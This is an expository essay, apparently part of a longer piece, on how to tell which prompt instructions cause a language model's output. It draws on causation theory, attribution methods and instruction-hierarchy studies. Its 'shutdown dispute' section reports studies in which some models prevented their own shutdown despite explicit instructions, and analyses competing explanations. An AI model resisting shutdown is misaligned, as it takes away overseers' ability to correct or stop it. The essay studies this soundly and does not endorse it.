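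*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) allows for chance by putting everything uncertain into a background variable, so that each setting of it has a definite outcome, and then assigning probabilities to the settings. The 100 imaginary occasions work the same way. When either instruction would have been enough, each has responsibility ½. When only instruction 3 would have been enough, it has responsibility 1 and instruction 4 has 0. Over the 97 replies without a price, instruction 3's responsibility averages between 0.58 and 0.61, and instruction 4's between 0.37 and 0.41. These averages depend on the assumption that each occasion has a definite outcome, and Beckers would object to the hidden variable here, as he does with random draws.

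### Necessary parts of sufficient sets

The NESS test is a rival account from legal theory. As *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) summarises it, something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that is sufficient for the effect. Instruction 3 passes because it is sufficient by itself, and so necessary to the set that contains only it. Each category B line also passes because the two are sufficient only together. The original Halpern-Pearl definition gives the same verdicts, and *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) gives conditions under which a version of the NESS test always agrees with Halpern and Pearl's account.

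Dyrkolbotn's own example is a harder case. Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison, Julie gives him a full one, and he dies. Any sufficient set must include Julie's dose, which makes Jane's unnecessary, so Jane isn't a cause under the NESS test. She isn't a cause under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition either, though she is under the two earlier versions. Dyrkolbotn thinks she contributed to the death and that a good theory should count her. He also points out an oddity in the modified definition. If Julie's only alternative had been to give half a dose, Jane would become part of the cause, even though neither woman did anything different.

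Prompts often combine a weak instruction with a strong one. Suppose "Never quote prices" is enough by itself to stop the model from quoting prices, while "Try to avoid talking about money" works only alongside some other discouragement. If the owner can only keep or delete the strong instruction, the weak one never makes a difference. If she can soften the strong one to "Quote prices only if the customer insists", the weak one may matter. As with a single instruction, whether the weak instruction matters depends on which alternatives she considers.

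### Searching for sets of words

Checking every set becomes impossible in long prompts. Urbaniak and colleagues note that exact methods for finding actual causes have to search an exponentially growing number of possible alterations. Their own method samples alterations at random and averages the results, which gives a graded score and suits outcomes that involve chance. But it can miss a dependence that appears only under a rare alteration. Two other methods search directly for a set of pieces that changes the output when the whole set is removed.

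Chang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *JoPA*, begin with the prompt "Write a story about the doctor and his patient". Deleting "doctor" changes the story little, because the model can guess the doctor from the patient, and the reverse also holds. A method that deletes one token at a time therefore gives both words low scores, and ranks "his" as the most important. JoPA (short for Joint Prompt Attribution) instead looks for the $k$ tokens that matter most when it masks them all at once. If $m$ marks which tokens stay visible, the aim is to find

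$$\max_m \; \left[\, p(Y \mid X) - p(Y \mid m \odot X) \,\right] \quad \text{with exactly } k \text{ tokens masked}$$

where $Y$ is the original response and $m \odot X$ is the prompt with the other tokens hidden. The search goes as follows:

1. Calculate once, from the model's gradients, how sensitive the response's probability is to each token.
2. Mask the $k$ most sensitive tokens.
3. Swap one masked token for a visible one, picking both at random but favouring sensitive tokens.
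4. Keep the swap if it makes the original response less probable, and otherwise undo it. Then return to step 3.

With enough swaps, this reaches a set that no single swap can improve, though a quite different set might still be better.

Chang and colleagues tested JoPA with $k = 3$ on two open models, Llama-2 and Vicuna, using 110 prompts from each of three datasets. Its largest advantage over Captum, which scores tokens one at a time, was on news items with Llama-2. There, masking JoPA's three tokens reduced the response's average probability per token to 60 per cent of its original value, compared with 91 per cent for Captum's top three and 94 per cent for three random tokens. In the other five comparisons, JoPA's advantage over Captum was 3 to 7 percentage points.

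JoPA chooses tokens to lower this probability, so it has some built-in advantage. The new responses that the models wrote after the masking are better evidence. In all six comparisons, these responses shared less wording with the originals under JoPA than under Captum, although the difference was sometimes tiny with Vicuna.

JoPA took about 15 seconds per prompt, while Captum took 19 to 30 minutes. This comparison probably overstates JoPA's speed advantage, because Captum as tested regenerated text for each deletion. Rescoring the original response once per deletion should be much faster.

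For the bookshop, JoPA has two drawbacks besides needing access to the model's gradients. First, it explains the wording of the whole reply, so the telephone number would dominate the result unless the owner rescored only the relevant words. Second, it always returns $k$ tokens. If she applied it to whole instructions with $k = 2$, it might return a redundant pair, a jointly needed pair, or an important instruction with an unimportant one, and she would still need the removal and isolation tests to find out which.

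### Prompt-counterfactual explanations

Goethals and colleagues look for sets of prompt pieces, of any size, that cause one target property of the output rather than its whole wording. A prompt-counterfactual explanation is a set of pieces whose masking brings the property's score below a threshold, where masking no smaller part of the set would do so. This is close to the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, with a threshold in place of a yes-or-no outcome. If either of two instructions is enough to produce the property, the explanation is the pair, whereas if both are needed, each is an explanation by itself.

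Researchers had long used counterfactual explanations for systems that make simple decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. Goethals and colleagues identify four challenges in extending them to language models:

- The output is free text instead of a decision. They pass it to a classifier, which scores one property, such as toxicity.
- The input is language, in which order and grammar matter, instead of a list of features. The experimenter has to choose the pieces, which could be words, sentences or entire documents.
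- Something has to take the place of a missing piece. They mostly use underscores, but a paraphrase is another option.
- The same prompt gives different outputs. They draw several and calculate a summary, such as the average score or the share of toxic replies.

Their search scores the original prompt, then masks each piece in turn. If masking a piece brings the score below the threshold, that piece is an explanation. The search then combines the remaining pieces, trying small sets before large ones and starting with those whose members had the most effect individually. Once a set succeeds, the search skips every larger set that contains it. It stops after five explanations or 60 seconds.

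Goethals and colleagues ran three case studies on two small open models, an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 1-billion-parameter OLMo. In the first, the models wrote news stories from headlines, and a classifier judged whether each story leaned to the right. One headline, about Robert F. Kennedy Jr. challenging Donald Trump to a debate, led Llama to write a right-leaning story in 8 of 10 runs. Masking "RFK" cut this to 3. Masking "accusation" and "after" together did too, but masking either word alone was not enough. The method doesn't show whether those two words were backups for each other or each had a modest effect that fell short of the threshold of 5.

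In the same headline, masking the word "to" cut OLMo's count from 8 to 1. The word "to" probably doesn't carry a political slant, so the underscores may have changed the story. Masking a few irrelevant words as a baseline would help check this. Ten runs is also a small sample. If a headline's true rate is 60 per cent, masking a word with no effect will give a count below 5 about one time in six.

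But the explanations contained some information. The researchers took the 20 words most overrepresented in them and found 100 new headlines rich in those words. OLMo's stories leaned right 49.8 per cent of the time for these headlines, against 38.3 per cent for random ones. Replacing the 20 words with synonyms cut the rate to 31.4 per cent.

The second study was about toxic text, which was so rare that the researchers drew 100 outputs for each prompt and set the threshold at 5. When they then wrote new prompts around five random words from the explanations, 3.0 per cent of OLMo's outputs were toxic, compared with 2.3 per cent when the words came from anywhere in the most toxic prompts and 0.6 per cent for the original dataset. With 100 samples of each kind, the gap between 3.0 and 2.3 could easily be chance, so there is little evidence that words from the explanations were better at producing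 toxic text than words from anywhere in the prompts.

In the third study, the models continued stories from long prompts, the pieces of the prompt were whole sentences, and the score was the average negativity of ten outputs. Of the three studies, this one is the closest to a prompt made of instructions, and sets mattered most here. The average explanation contained just over two sentences, compared with 1.04 to 1.15 words in the other studies. One prompt included a sentence that called any infringement on dog ownership immoral and another that called coercion against a person's dog immoral. Masking only one of them was not enough, but masking both cut negativity from 0.96 to zero in Llama's stories and from 0.99 to zero in OLMo's. In a few cases, the search ran out of time before it found any explanation.

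This method would work well for the bookshop owner at the rates given earlier for instructions 3 and 4. Masking either instruction would slightly lower the rate of replies without a price, so she would test that pair first. At 100 replies per version, she would need 900 replies to cover the original prompt, seven single maskings and one pair. But if the two instructions were perfectly redundant, masking either one would have no effect, and she would have no reason to test that pair before the other 20. She could then need as many as 2,900 replies. She can avoid most of that by first reading her prompt, deleting every line that mentions prices or cost, and putting the lines back one at a time to see which are enough by themselves.

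## What if one instruction outranks another?

The bookshop's reply stays in French if the owner deletes either her own request for French or the customer's, so removal tests give the same result for both requests. But companies generally intend a shop's instructions to prevail when they conflict with a customer's. If the model works that way, it may have answered in French because the shop asked, and the customer's request would have had an effect only if the shop's were missing.

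### The sergeant and the major

Lewis (2000), in *Causation As Influence*, describes a sergeant and a major who shout "Advance!" at the same moment. The soldiers hear both orders and advance. They know they must obey the major, who outranks the sergeant, if the orders conflict, but here the orders are the same. Although either order would have been enough by itself, Lewis thinks the soldiers advance because of the major's order, which he says "trumps" the sergeant's.

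Jonathan Schaffer is credited with discovering trumping. In *Trumping Preemption* (2000), he imagines a law of nature under which the first spell cast each day takes effect at midnight. At noon Merlin casts a spell to turn a prince into a frog, and at six Morgana casts the same spell. At midnight the prince becomes a frog. Schaffer holds that Merlin's spell is a cause and Morgana's isn't, because only the first spell each day takes effect under the law.

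This was a problem for Lewis's earlier theory, which defined causes by chains of events in which each event depends on the one before. The prince would still have become a frog without Merlin's spell, so the result doesn't depend on the spell directly. There is no chain to trace either. Collins explains in *Counterfactuals, Causation, and Preemption* that spells in the example act at a distance by stipulation, with nothing in between.

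The two stories differ in a way that matters for prompts. Merlin's law applies every day, whether or not the spells agree, but the soldiers' rule, as Lewis states it, only covers conflicting orders, and these orders didn't conflict. To conclude that the soldiers advanced because of the major, we have to assume they were already attending to him rather than to the sergeant.

### Changing an order instead of deleting it

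Lewis distinguishes the officers by asking what would have happened if their orders had been different. If the major had shouted "Take cover!", the soldiers would have taken cover. If the sergeant had shouted "Take cover!" while the major shouted "Advance!", they would still have advanced.

He calls this kind of dependence influence. An alteration of an event is a version of it, or a close alternative, that differs slightly in time or manner. An event $C$ influences an event $E$ if there is a substantial range of alterations $C_1, C_2, \dots$, none of them too distant from what actually happened, and a range $E_1, E_2, \dots$, at least some of which differ, such that

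$$\text{if } C_i \text{ had occurred, } E_i \text{ would have occurred, for each } i.$$

A removal test considers only one alternative to an instruction, its absence. Lewis's account of influence considers many alternatives and treats influence as a matter of degree. Lewis needs degrees because almost everything affects an event slightly. A distant planet's gravity alters the path of a thrown rock, and almost any edit to a prompt shifts the probability of some token. We can neglect such effects when another influence is much larger.

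The owner can run a substitution test on the two requests by changing one to ask for German and leaving the other alone. The customer wrote in English, so we assume that the model answers in English if nobody asks for another language.

| Shop asks for | Customer asks for | Reply if the model obeys the shop | Reply if it obeys the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | French | French | French |
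| Nothing | French | French | French |
| French | Nothing | French | French |
| German | German | German | German |
| German | French | German | French |
| French | German | French | German |

Only the last two rows can separate the effects of the two requests. The owner needs both, because a model that tends to use French would appear to follow the customer in one and the shop in the other.

Lewis limits his theory to deterministic laws, so for a language model she has to compare rates. Suppose she runs each of the last two versions 100 times and, in both, gets 84 replies in the language the shop asked for, 12 in the language the customer asked for and 4 in English (the numbers are invented). If both requests were originally for French, then changing the shop's to German produces 84 German replies, while changing the customer's produces 12. The shop's request has much more influence, though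 the customer's has some.

### Which changes count?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection to Lewis's treatment of the soldiers. If the sergeant had shouted a different order before the major spoke, the soldiers would have obeyed it, so the sergeant has some influence too. Lewis must reply that this alteration is too distant from what actually happened to count, and he then needs a way to measure that distance.

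The owner has the same difficulty. If the customer writes "Please answer in German", the model may stick to French. If she writes "I can't read French, so please answer in German", it may well switch, because she has given a reason. A conclusion about an instruction's influence should therefore state the wording of the substitute. A good starting point is to change only the name of the language.

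Sometimes no suitable substitute exists. Collins describes a version of the magic story in which Merlin knows only one spell and can cast it only at noon. Because he can't vary the spell or cast it earlier, it has no influence in Lewis's sense, yet it still seems to be the cause. Suppose the shop's software had a checkbox for French instead of a text field. If the owner unticked it, the reply would still be in French because of the customer's request, and the owner would have no way to ask for German. In practice, this objection is less serious for prompts, since an experimenter can usually write any substitute she likes.

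Substitution can also miss a cause when something corrects the result afterwards. Lewis discusses a case from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt in which a neuroscientist reads Jones's brain and predicts that he will behave as she wants, so she does nothing. If she had predicted otherwise, she would have taken control. Jones's brain state causes his behaviour, even though he would have behaved the same way whatever that state had been.

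A shop's website might similarly run a second program that translates any reply that isn't in French. If the owner changed both requests to German, customers would still read French, and she might conclude that neither request mattered. But the original reply was already in French, so the translator didn't change it. Lewis deals with such cases by tracing the influence one step at a time. The requests influence the model's draft, and the draft determines what the customer reads as long as the translator doesn't change it. The owner can do the same by testing whether changing the requests changes the draft.

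### Are both requests causes?

Some philosophers deny that trumping is a separate kind of causation. Bernstein reports in *A Closer Look at Trumping* that Hitchcock and, separately, Paul and Hall have argued that it is just overdetermination. On that view, if overdetermining causes are causes, the sergeant's order and the major's are both causes. Hitchcock (2011) concludes in *Trumping and contrastive causation* that there is little reason to treat trumping as one cause preempting another.

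Bernstein argues that the answer depends on when the mechanism chooses between the causes. Her example is a safe that locks at midnight in response to the day's first lock command. One remote control sends the command at 6 am and another sends it at noon. There are two ways the safe could work:

- **Early decision.** The safe settles on the 6 am command as soon as it arrives, and this switches off the noon command. The noon command never gets as far as the lock, so it isn't a cause. This is ordinary preemption.
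- **Late decision.** Both signals stay active until midnight, when the safe checks their times and acts on the earlier one. Each signal reaches the lock, and each would have been enough to close it.

In the late case, Bernstein counts the noon command as "a funny sort of cause", because everything needed to lock the safe was in place apart from the safe's choice. She calls this asymmetric overdetermination, in which both commands are causes but the noon command is less of a cause than the 6 am one.

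Bernstein's own example of a university course shows why this is hard to accept. Suzy and Billy both apply for the last place on the course. At midnight the computer checks the application times and admits Suzy, who applied first. Billy's application would have filled the place if Suzy hadn't applied, but it seems odd to say that his application helped fill the place Suzy now has. Bernstein could reply that this seems odd only because we are thinking of the rule, and that both applications reached the computer in the same way. But the rule is part of how the computer works, and the computer still decides against Billy, even if, as she says, it decides late.

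A language model could work in either way. It conditions on both requests whenever it chooses a token, which looks like a late decision. But it could also settle on the shop's request while processing the prompt and make little use of the customer's afterwards. Both ways would give the same results in the table of substitutions, so telling them apart requires evidence from inside the model.

### When the test creates the conflict

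The original requests were for the same thing, but the informative rows of the table contain requests that conflict. The owner may therefore have learned how the model resolves conflicts, which may not be how it responded to the original requests. The same objection applies to Lewis's soldiers, because their rule applies only when orders conflict.

A simple model of the choice shows how the test can mislead. Suppose the shop's request adds 4 points to whichever language it names, the customer's request adds 2, and English gets 1 point because the customer wrote in English. The probability of each language is proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$. If the shop asks for German and the customer for French, the probabilities are

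$$\frac{e^4}{e^4 + e^2 + e^1} \approx 0.84, \qquad \frac{e^2}{e^4 + e^2 + e^1} \approx 0.11, \qquad \frac{e^1}{e^4 + e^2 + e^1} \approx 0.04$$

for German, French and English. These are close to the invented counts, but here neither request trumps the other. When both ask for French, their points add up to 6, and the customer's request supplies two of them. The owner would be wrong to call it an idle backup. Lewis allows for this possibility when he says that a supposed backup which makes roughly as much difference as the main cause is really a joint cause. The customer's request makes a smaller difference, so on his account it would be a joint cause to a lesser degree.

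The owner can look for this kind of pooling without creating a conflict. She keeps the shop's request for French, deletes the customer's, and checks whether French becomes less likely:

| Requests for French | Score for French minus score for English | Probability of French |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 5 | 99.3% |
| Shop's only | 3 | 95.3% |
| Customer's only | 1 | 73.1% |

If the shop's request completely overrides the customer's, deleting the customer's should leave the probability unchanged. If both requests contribute, the probability falls by about four percentage points. About 300 runs of each version would usually be enough to detect that drop, and fewer would be enough if she could see the probabilities of the first few tokens.

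Finding no change is harder to interpret, because the shop's request may already have brought the probability close to 100 per cent. She could weaken the shop's request to "French is preferred" and try again, so that the customer's request has more room to show an effect. But this changes the prompt, and the model may treat a preference differently from a rule.

An instruction's rank might also affect a model's output only when instructions conflict. The two requests for French could then have contributed equally to the original reply, even though the shop's request takes priority in a conflict. No experiment with conflicting prompts can rule this out. The counts of 84 and 12 are good evidence that the model gives the shop's request priority in conflicts, but weaker evidence that the shop's request alone produced the French reply.

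### Recording which route operated

In trumping, nothing visibly stops the backup cause. More often, one cause preempts another by taking effect first. In an example Halpern takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters the bottle. Billy's would have shattered it a moment later, but we wouldn't call his throw a cause.

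Halpern first tries a causal model that records only whether Suzy throws ($ST$), whether Billy throws ($BT$) and whether the bottle shatters ($BS$), with the equation

$$BS = ST \lor BT$$

where $\lor$ means "or". Suzy and Billy play identical parts in this equation, so any definition of causation has to treat them alike. The model can't distinguish Suzy's rock arriving first from both rocks arriving together.

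One repair is to let the bottle have three states: intact, shattered as a result of Suzy's rock, and shattered as a result of Billy's. This gives the right answer, but Halpern says that it "borders on cheating", since anyone who fills in the state must already know which rock was the cause. He prefers to add variables for whether each rock hits the intact bottle, $SH$ and $BH$. The usual equations are

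$$SH = ST, \qquad BH = BT \land \neg SH, \qquad BS = SH \lor BH$$

where $\land$ means "and" and $\neg$ means "not". Billy's rock in fact missed. If we hold that fixed and suppose that Suzy didn't throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition. Cancelling Billy's throw changes nothing, whichever facts we hold fixed.

The missing price could have the same structure. Suppose the model reaches the customer's question about cost and, because of instruction 4, gives her the telephone number. It has now dealt with the question and never comes close to writing a price, so the ban in instruction 3 has nothing to stop. Let $A_3$ and $A_4$ record whether each instruction is in the prompt, $T$ whether the model sends the customer to the telephone, $R$ whether the ban stops a price that the model would otherwise have given, and $N$ whether the price is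 missing. Then

$$T = A_4, \qquad R = A_3 \land \neg T, \qquad N = T \lor R$$

Instruction 4 corresponds to Suzy and instruction 3 to Billy. The earlier analysis had to treat the two instructions as equals because it recorded only the instructions and the missing price.

These equations are a hypothesis about how the model works, and the same outputs also fit the opposite order. The ban might first rule out a price, and the model might then offer the telephone number as a substitute. In that case $R$ would come before $T$, and instruction 3 would be the cause. The wording of the reply sometimes helps to distinguish the two. If the reply mentions a rule against quoting prices, the ban probably played a part, but "For the price, please ring us" is less informative. The wording usually doesn't help with the two requests for French, because a French sentence looks the same whichever request produced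 it.

The choice of variables also matters in the language case. If the causal model records only whether each request is present, the requests are redundant and each is part of a joint cause. If each request can also name German, and the language model always obeys the shop, then the shop's request is a cause by itself, because changing it to German changes the reply and changing the customer's doesn't. The definition then agrees with Lewis. Halpern accepts that verdicts depend on the causal model, and thinks that many disagreements about causes are really about which causal model best describes the situation.

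### The intended ranking

OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranks OpenAI's own system messages first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's, so the bookshop's request for French should override a customer's request for German.

Anthropic's constitution also generally gives operators more trust than users, but the order isn't strict, and users keep some protections that an operator can't remove. When instructions seem to conflict because the operator didn't foresee a situation, Claude should consider what the operator would most plausibly want. The shop's owner may have written "Answer in French" because she assumed that her customers spoke French, and she might want a customer who asks for German to get a German reply. This complicates the substitution test, since a model that answers in German may have either overruled the shop's instruction or interpreted it.

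*How Language Models Choose Sides* and other studies have found that models don't always follow the intended ranking. In *Control Illusion*, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested six models on conflicts between simple instructions, such as two incompatible formats. Putting an instruction in the system prompt didn't reliably make the models follow it over the conflicting one. The models also preferred certain kinds of constraint regardless of which message contained them, so the content of an instruction can matter more than its rank.

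*IHEval* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on nine tasks, and the best open model resolved only 48 per cent of conflicts correctly. Newer models may do better than those in the two 2025 studies, so an owner should test the model she uses.

A model may disobey the higher-ranked instruction because it is bad at following that instruction even unopposed, rather than because it ignores rank. A test of rank therefore needs a version of the prompt in which the higher-ranked instruction appears alone. If the model answers in German 70 per cent of the time when only the shop asks for it, and 65 per cent of the time when a customer also asks for French, the small drop suggests that the customer's request had little effect.

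Rank also tends to go with position. The system prompt comes first and the customer's message comes last, so a model that follows the most recent instruction will seem to rank customers above shops. To check for this, the owner can put both requests in the same message and swap their order. If the model usually follows whichever request comes later, position probably explains at least part of the original result.

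She can study several influences at once by testing every combination of them, which is called a factorial experiment. She might vary which language the shop asks for, with the customer always asking for the other, and whether each request is plain or emphatic. The results from these eight prompts would also show whether the customer's emphasis matters less when the shop is emphatic too.

### The shutdown dispute

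The most public disagreement about conflicting instructions concerns models that prevent their own shutdown. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, gave models a task in an environment that would shut down before they had finished. Some models prevented the shutdown, even when instructed to allow it.

One explanation is that these models tend to keep themselves running. Another is that they had two instructions, to finish the task and to allow the shutdown, and took the task to be more important. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested the second explanation on Gemini 2.5 Pro by making the prompt clearer, in tests of 1,000 episodes:

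| Prompt | Episodes in which the model complied with shutdown |
|---|---|
| Basic version | 7% |
| With a warning about the shutdown | 84% |
| With an explicit statement that allowing shutdown takes precedence | 100% |

The last prompt had no failures in 1,000 episodes, so its true failure rate is probably below 0.3 per cent. These effects are too large to be due to chance.

The results make it unlikely that this model had a strong drive to keep running in this environment. The added statement only ranked two instructions, and a model with such a drive would presumably still have resisted shutdown at least sometimes. If ambiguity explained the resistance, compliance should rise as the prompt became clearer, and it did.

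Palisade's results are harder to explain by ambiguity alone. In more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, Palisade found large differences between models, and some often failed to comply with an explicit instruction to allow shutdown. The lowest compliance rate was about 3 per cent. Palisade also found that clearer and stronger instructions affected the results, so the two groups agree that wording matters.

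Palisade found that models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. If the models had been applying the intended ranking, moving the instruction to the system prompt should have made them more obedient. This counts against the idea that they had simply worked out which instruction had more authority. But it doesn't show that they were trying to survive, because a model that favours recent instructions, or those next to its task description, would behave the same way.

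Neither set of results shows what caused the original behaviour. The Google DeepMind argument relies on the assumption that if a new instruction removed the behaviour, the old instructions caused it, which isn't always true. If the bookshop's assistant insulted customers, adding "Never insult customers" might stop the insults whether they came from an instruction to be witty or from the model's own tendencies. Stopping them would show only that an instruction can override the behaviour.

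The Google DeepMind result is better evidence than this example because the added statement set a priority rather than only forbidding the unwanted behaviour. But a sentence that gives shutdown precedence also makes shutdown more prominent by mentioning it again. To separate these effects, an experimenter could instead repeat the instruction to allow shutdown, with similar length and emphasis but no mention of precedence. If compliance rose just as much, the increase would not be due to the ranking itself.

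A more direct test would change the instruction suspected of causing the behaviour:

| Change to the original prompt | If the instruction to finish the task was responsible | If the model tends to keep running whatever its task |
|---|---|---|
| State that shutdown takes precedence | Compliance rises | Compliance may also rise |
| Replace "finish every problem" with "stop whenever you like" | Compliance rises | Compliance stays low |
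| State that finishing the task takes precedence | Compliance falls or stays low | Compliance stays low |

Only the second row clearly separates the explanations, and even in that row, a rise in compliance wouldn't show that the instruction was the whole cause. A model might be inclined to finish any task it has started, and an instruction to finish might strengthen that inclination. Different models given the same instruction could then comply at very different rates, as Palisade's thirteen models did.

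## Can the model's internal workings show which instruction was used?

To find out whether the shop's request or the customer's produced the French reply, we need a record of some intermediate step, such as which rock reached the bottle first in the earlier example. A language model's intermediate steps are calculations, which anyone with a copy of the model can record and change.

### Layers, activations and attention

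A language model turns each token of the prompt into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to every token's list. The numbers computed inside the model are its activations. Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. It consists of several heads working in parallel, and each head gives every earlier token a weight that sets how much information it takes from that token. After the last layer, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token and converts the logits into probabilities.

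Information can only move forwards through the text, so the activations at the customer's request can depend on the shop's earlier request, but not the other way round. If the model selects one request before it starts to write, it must do so while processing the customer's message or the text that follows it.

### Activation patching

Activation patching means copying activations from one run of a model into another. Suppose the shop's request is the only one that mentions language, and the reply opens with "Bonjour" if it asks for French and "Hallo" if it asks for German. An experimenter could look for the place where the model holds the requested language as follows:

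1. Run the French prompt and save the activations.
2. Run the German prompt and record the logits of "Bonjour" and "Hallo".
3. Run the German prompt again, but overwrite the activations at one layer and one token with those from the French run.
4. Measure how far the output has moved back towards French.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for other layers and tokens.

The second prompt could also leave the request out, but changing one word keeps the other tokens in the same positions.

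For step 4, Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend the difference between the two logits. Writing $LD$ for the logit of "Bonjour" minus the logit of "Hallo", the restored effect is

$$R = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{German}}}{LD_{\text{French}} - LD_{\text{German}}}$$

If $LD$ is 4 in the French run, −4 in the German run and 2 after the patch, then $R = 6/8 = 0.75$. A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the French result. Zhang and Nanda prefer this measure to the probability of "Bonjour" because a probability can miss components that make the answer less likely. If "Bonjour" is already very unlikely in the German run, a patch that makes it even less likely will hardly change its probability.

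The experimenter can also copy activations in the other direction, from the German run into the French one, to see which of them break the French reply. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the two directions test different things. Restoring the French reply shows that the copied activations were sufficient for it, and breaking it shows that the overwritten ones were necessary. These are the isolation and removal tests applied to parts of the model, and they can miss the same effects when parts are redundant or jointly needed.

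Pola and Balasubramanian (2025), in *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, used patching to trace an instruction through the layers of three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. In one task, the prompt listed two facts, such as "glyph: sigma" and "fruit: orange", and named the field to return. One layer at a time, they replaced the activations at the field's name with those from a prompt that named the other field. This usually switched the answer in the early layers, but rarely did after a certain layer. As a control, they replaced activations at tokens that were the same in both prompts, and this never switched the answer.

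In the largest model, patching the last token of the prompt had no effect in the early layers. It began to switch answers only after the layers where patching the field's name had an effect. By then, the information had apparently moved to later tokens. So if patching the word "French" has no effect in a late layer, the instruction may still have influenced the output, because its information may already have moved. These prompts were short and the answers were single words, so the same pattern may not hold for a long system prompt.

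### What replaces the activation

Instead of using a second prompt, an experimenter can overwrite activations with zeros, with their average over many prompts, or with values from a run with random noise added to the input. The choice can considerably change the result. Zhang and Nanda studied how GPT-2 XL, an older open model, recalls facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. In one experiment, they corrupted the landmark's name, then restored activations in several neighbouring layers. The peak effect of restoring them was two to five times higher when the name was corrupted with noise than when it was swapped for another landmark. They recommend swapping, because noise can put the model in a state that no ordinary prompt would produce.

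Averages have a different problem. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that replacing an activation with its average over many prompts deletes only the information that varies between those prompts. Suppose the bookshop owner averaged over 1,000 customer messages, all sent with her usual system prompt. Every prompt asks for French, so the average would still contain the request, and the replies would stay in French even if she had overwritten the right activations. She would need to average over prompts that ask for different languages.

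### Predicting removals from attention

Patching takes an extra run for every layer and token tested. Using attention weights takes much less computation because the model calculates them anyway. A common approach averages the weights over all heads to estimate which parts of the prompt the model used. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that this gave poor attributions for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, even though earlier work had found it effective for some other models.

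In one of their examples, the model had to give the length of a player's shortest field goal from a report of an American football game. One head gave high weights to the three distances the player had kicked, while two others focused on seemingly unrelated words. The average over all heads was highest for an apparently arbitrary token. Heads do different jobs, so an average mixes useful weights with irrelevant ones. Even a high weight in a useful head shows only that the head took information from a token, which later layers may not have used.

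Their method, AT2 (short for Attribution with Attention), learns how far to rely on each head. The score of a source $s$, which could be a sentence or an instruction, is

$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{\ell} \sum_{h} \theta_{\ell h}\, A_{\ell h}(s)$$

where $A_{\ell h}(s)$ is the total weight that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to the source's tokens, averaged over the tokens of the reply, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ is the learned coefficient for that head.

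AT2 is trained to predict the effect of removing text. For each of 2,000 examples, Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed random sets of tokens 32 times and recorded the log-odds of the original response each time. They then adjusted the coefficients so that the summed scores of the remaining tokens correlated with these log-odds as closely as possible. AT2 needs only one set of coefficients per model, whereas ContextCite fits new weights for every response.

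AT2 was tested on Phi-3.5-mini, a Llama model and a small reasoning model from DeepSeek. It predicted the effects of new removals about as well as the older approach, which fits a separate model to many removals for each response. It did so even when trained on a general dataset rather than on the task in question. Training takes about 64,000 passes through the model, but scoring a new response then takes less than half the time of a single pass. The older approach needs at least 32 passes per response for similar accuracy, so AT2 needs less computation overall after about 2,000 responses.

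However, AT2 can't determine which request produced the French reply. It predicts the results of removal tests by adding up scores, so it can't represent two requests that are each enough alone to produce the reply. Also, Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested it on passages of information and on models' own reasoning, rather than on system prompts.

### Where the model represents an instruction

In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) looked for where a model represents an instruction before applying it. They studied OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on eight simple tasks, such as "Given an adjective, state its antonym." They ran each instruction with a query and saved the activations at the instruction's last token, its final punctuation mark. Then they ran the query with a filler token in front of it instead of the instruction, and copied the saved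 activations onto the filler.

The right answer moved up the model's ranking of possible next tokens, so the activations at a single punctuation mark contained enough information about the instruction to influence the answer. Bigoulaeva and colleagues call these activations instruction vectors. They contain no information about the query because it comes later in the prompt.

Copying two layers at once had more effect than the separate effects of the two layers added together:

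$$f(x_i \cup x_j) \;\ge\; f(x_i) + f(x_j)$$

Here $f$ is the improvement and $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the activations from layers $i$ and $j$. When the instruction was to state whether an animal can fly, layers 3 and 7 worked well together but much less well separately. The researchers found this pattern, which they call superadditivity, for every model and task they tested.

Some of the apparent superadditivity could come from how they measured improvement. Their main measure is 1 divided by the answer's rank, which rises by 0.09 when the answer climbs from 100th to 10th place and by 0.9 when it climbs from 10th to first. Two equal improvements in the answer's logit could therefore look superadditive. But they report the same pattern for the logits, so the measure is probably not the whole explanation.

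A simple linear classifier could identify the task from the vectors with over 98 per cent accuracy, across 200 rewordings of each instruction. But the way the model uses the vectors complicates any method that adds up contributions from separate parts of a model. Patching one layer at a time can give two important layers low scores, just as an isolation test finds no effect for either of the category B lines. AT2 also adds up contributions, and its coefficients don't show how much each head contributes on its own. Experiments can separately check how accurately it predicts removals.

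The study doesn't show that two separate instructions combine in this way, since it patched layers within one instruction. Its account of how the vectors work is also tentative. Bigoulaeva and colleagues found that several of the instructions activated much the same heads in the early layers but different ones in the later layers. They conclude that the vectors select which later pathways the model uses. But they traced these pathways only in the 1-billion-parameter models, followed only the strongest attention links, and didn't intervene on the pathways to confirm their role.

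### Information that is present but unused

When two instructions conflict, researchers can look inside the model for signs of which one it will follow. In *Who is In Charge?*, Zeng (2025) divided the logit of the reply's first token between the two instructions by summing what every attention head carried from each instruction's tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, the system and user instructions pushed this logit in opposite directions in about 26 per cent of conflicts. The same calculation could give each request for French a share of the logit of "Bonjour", but it would miss any information from the requests that passed through other tokens first.

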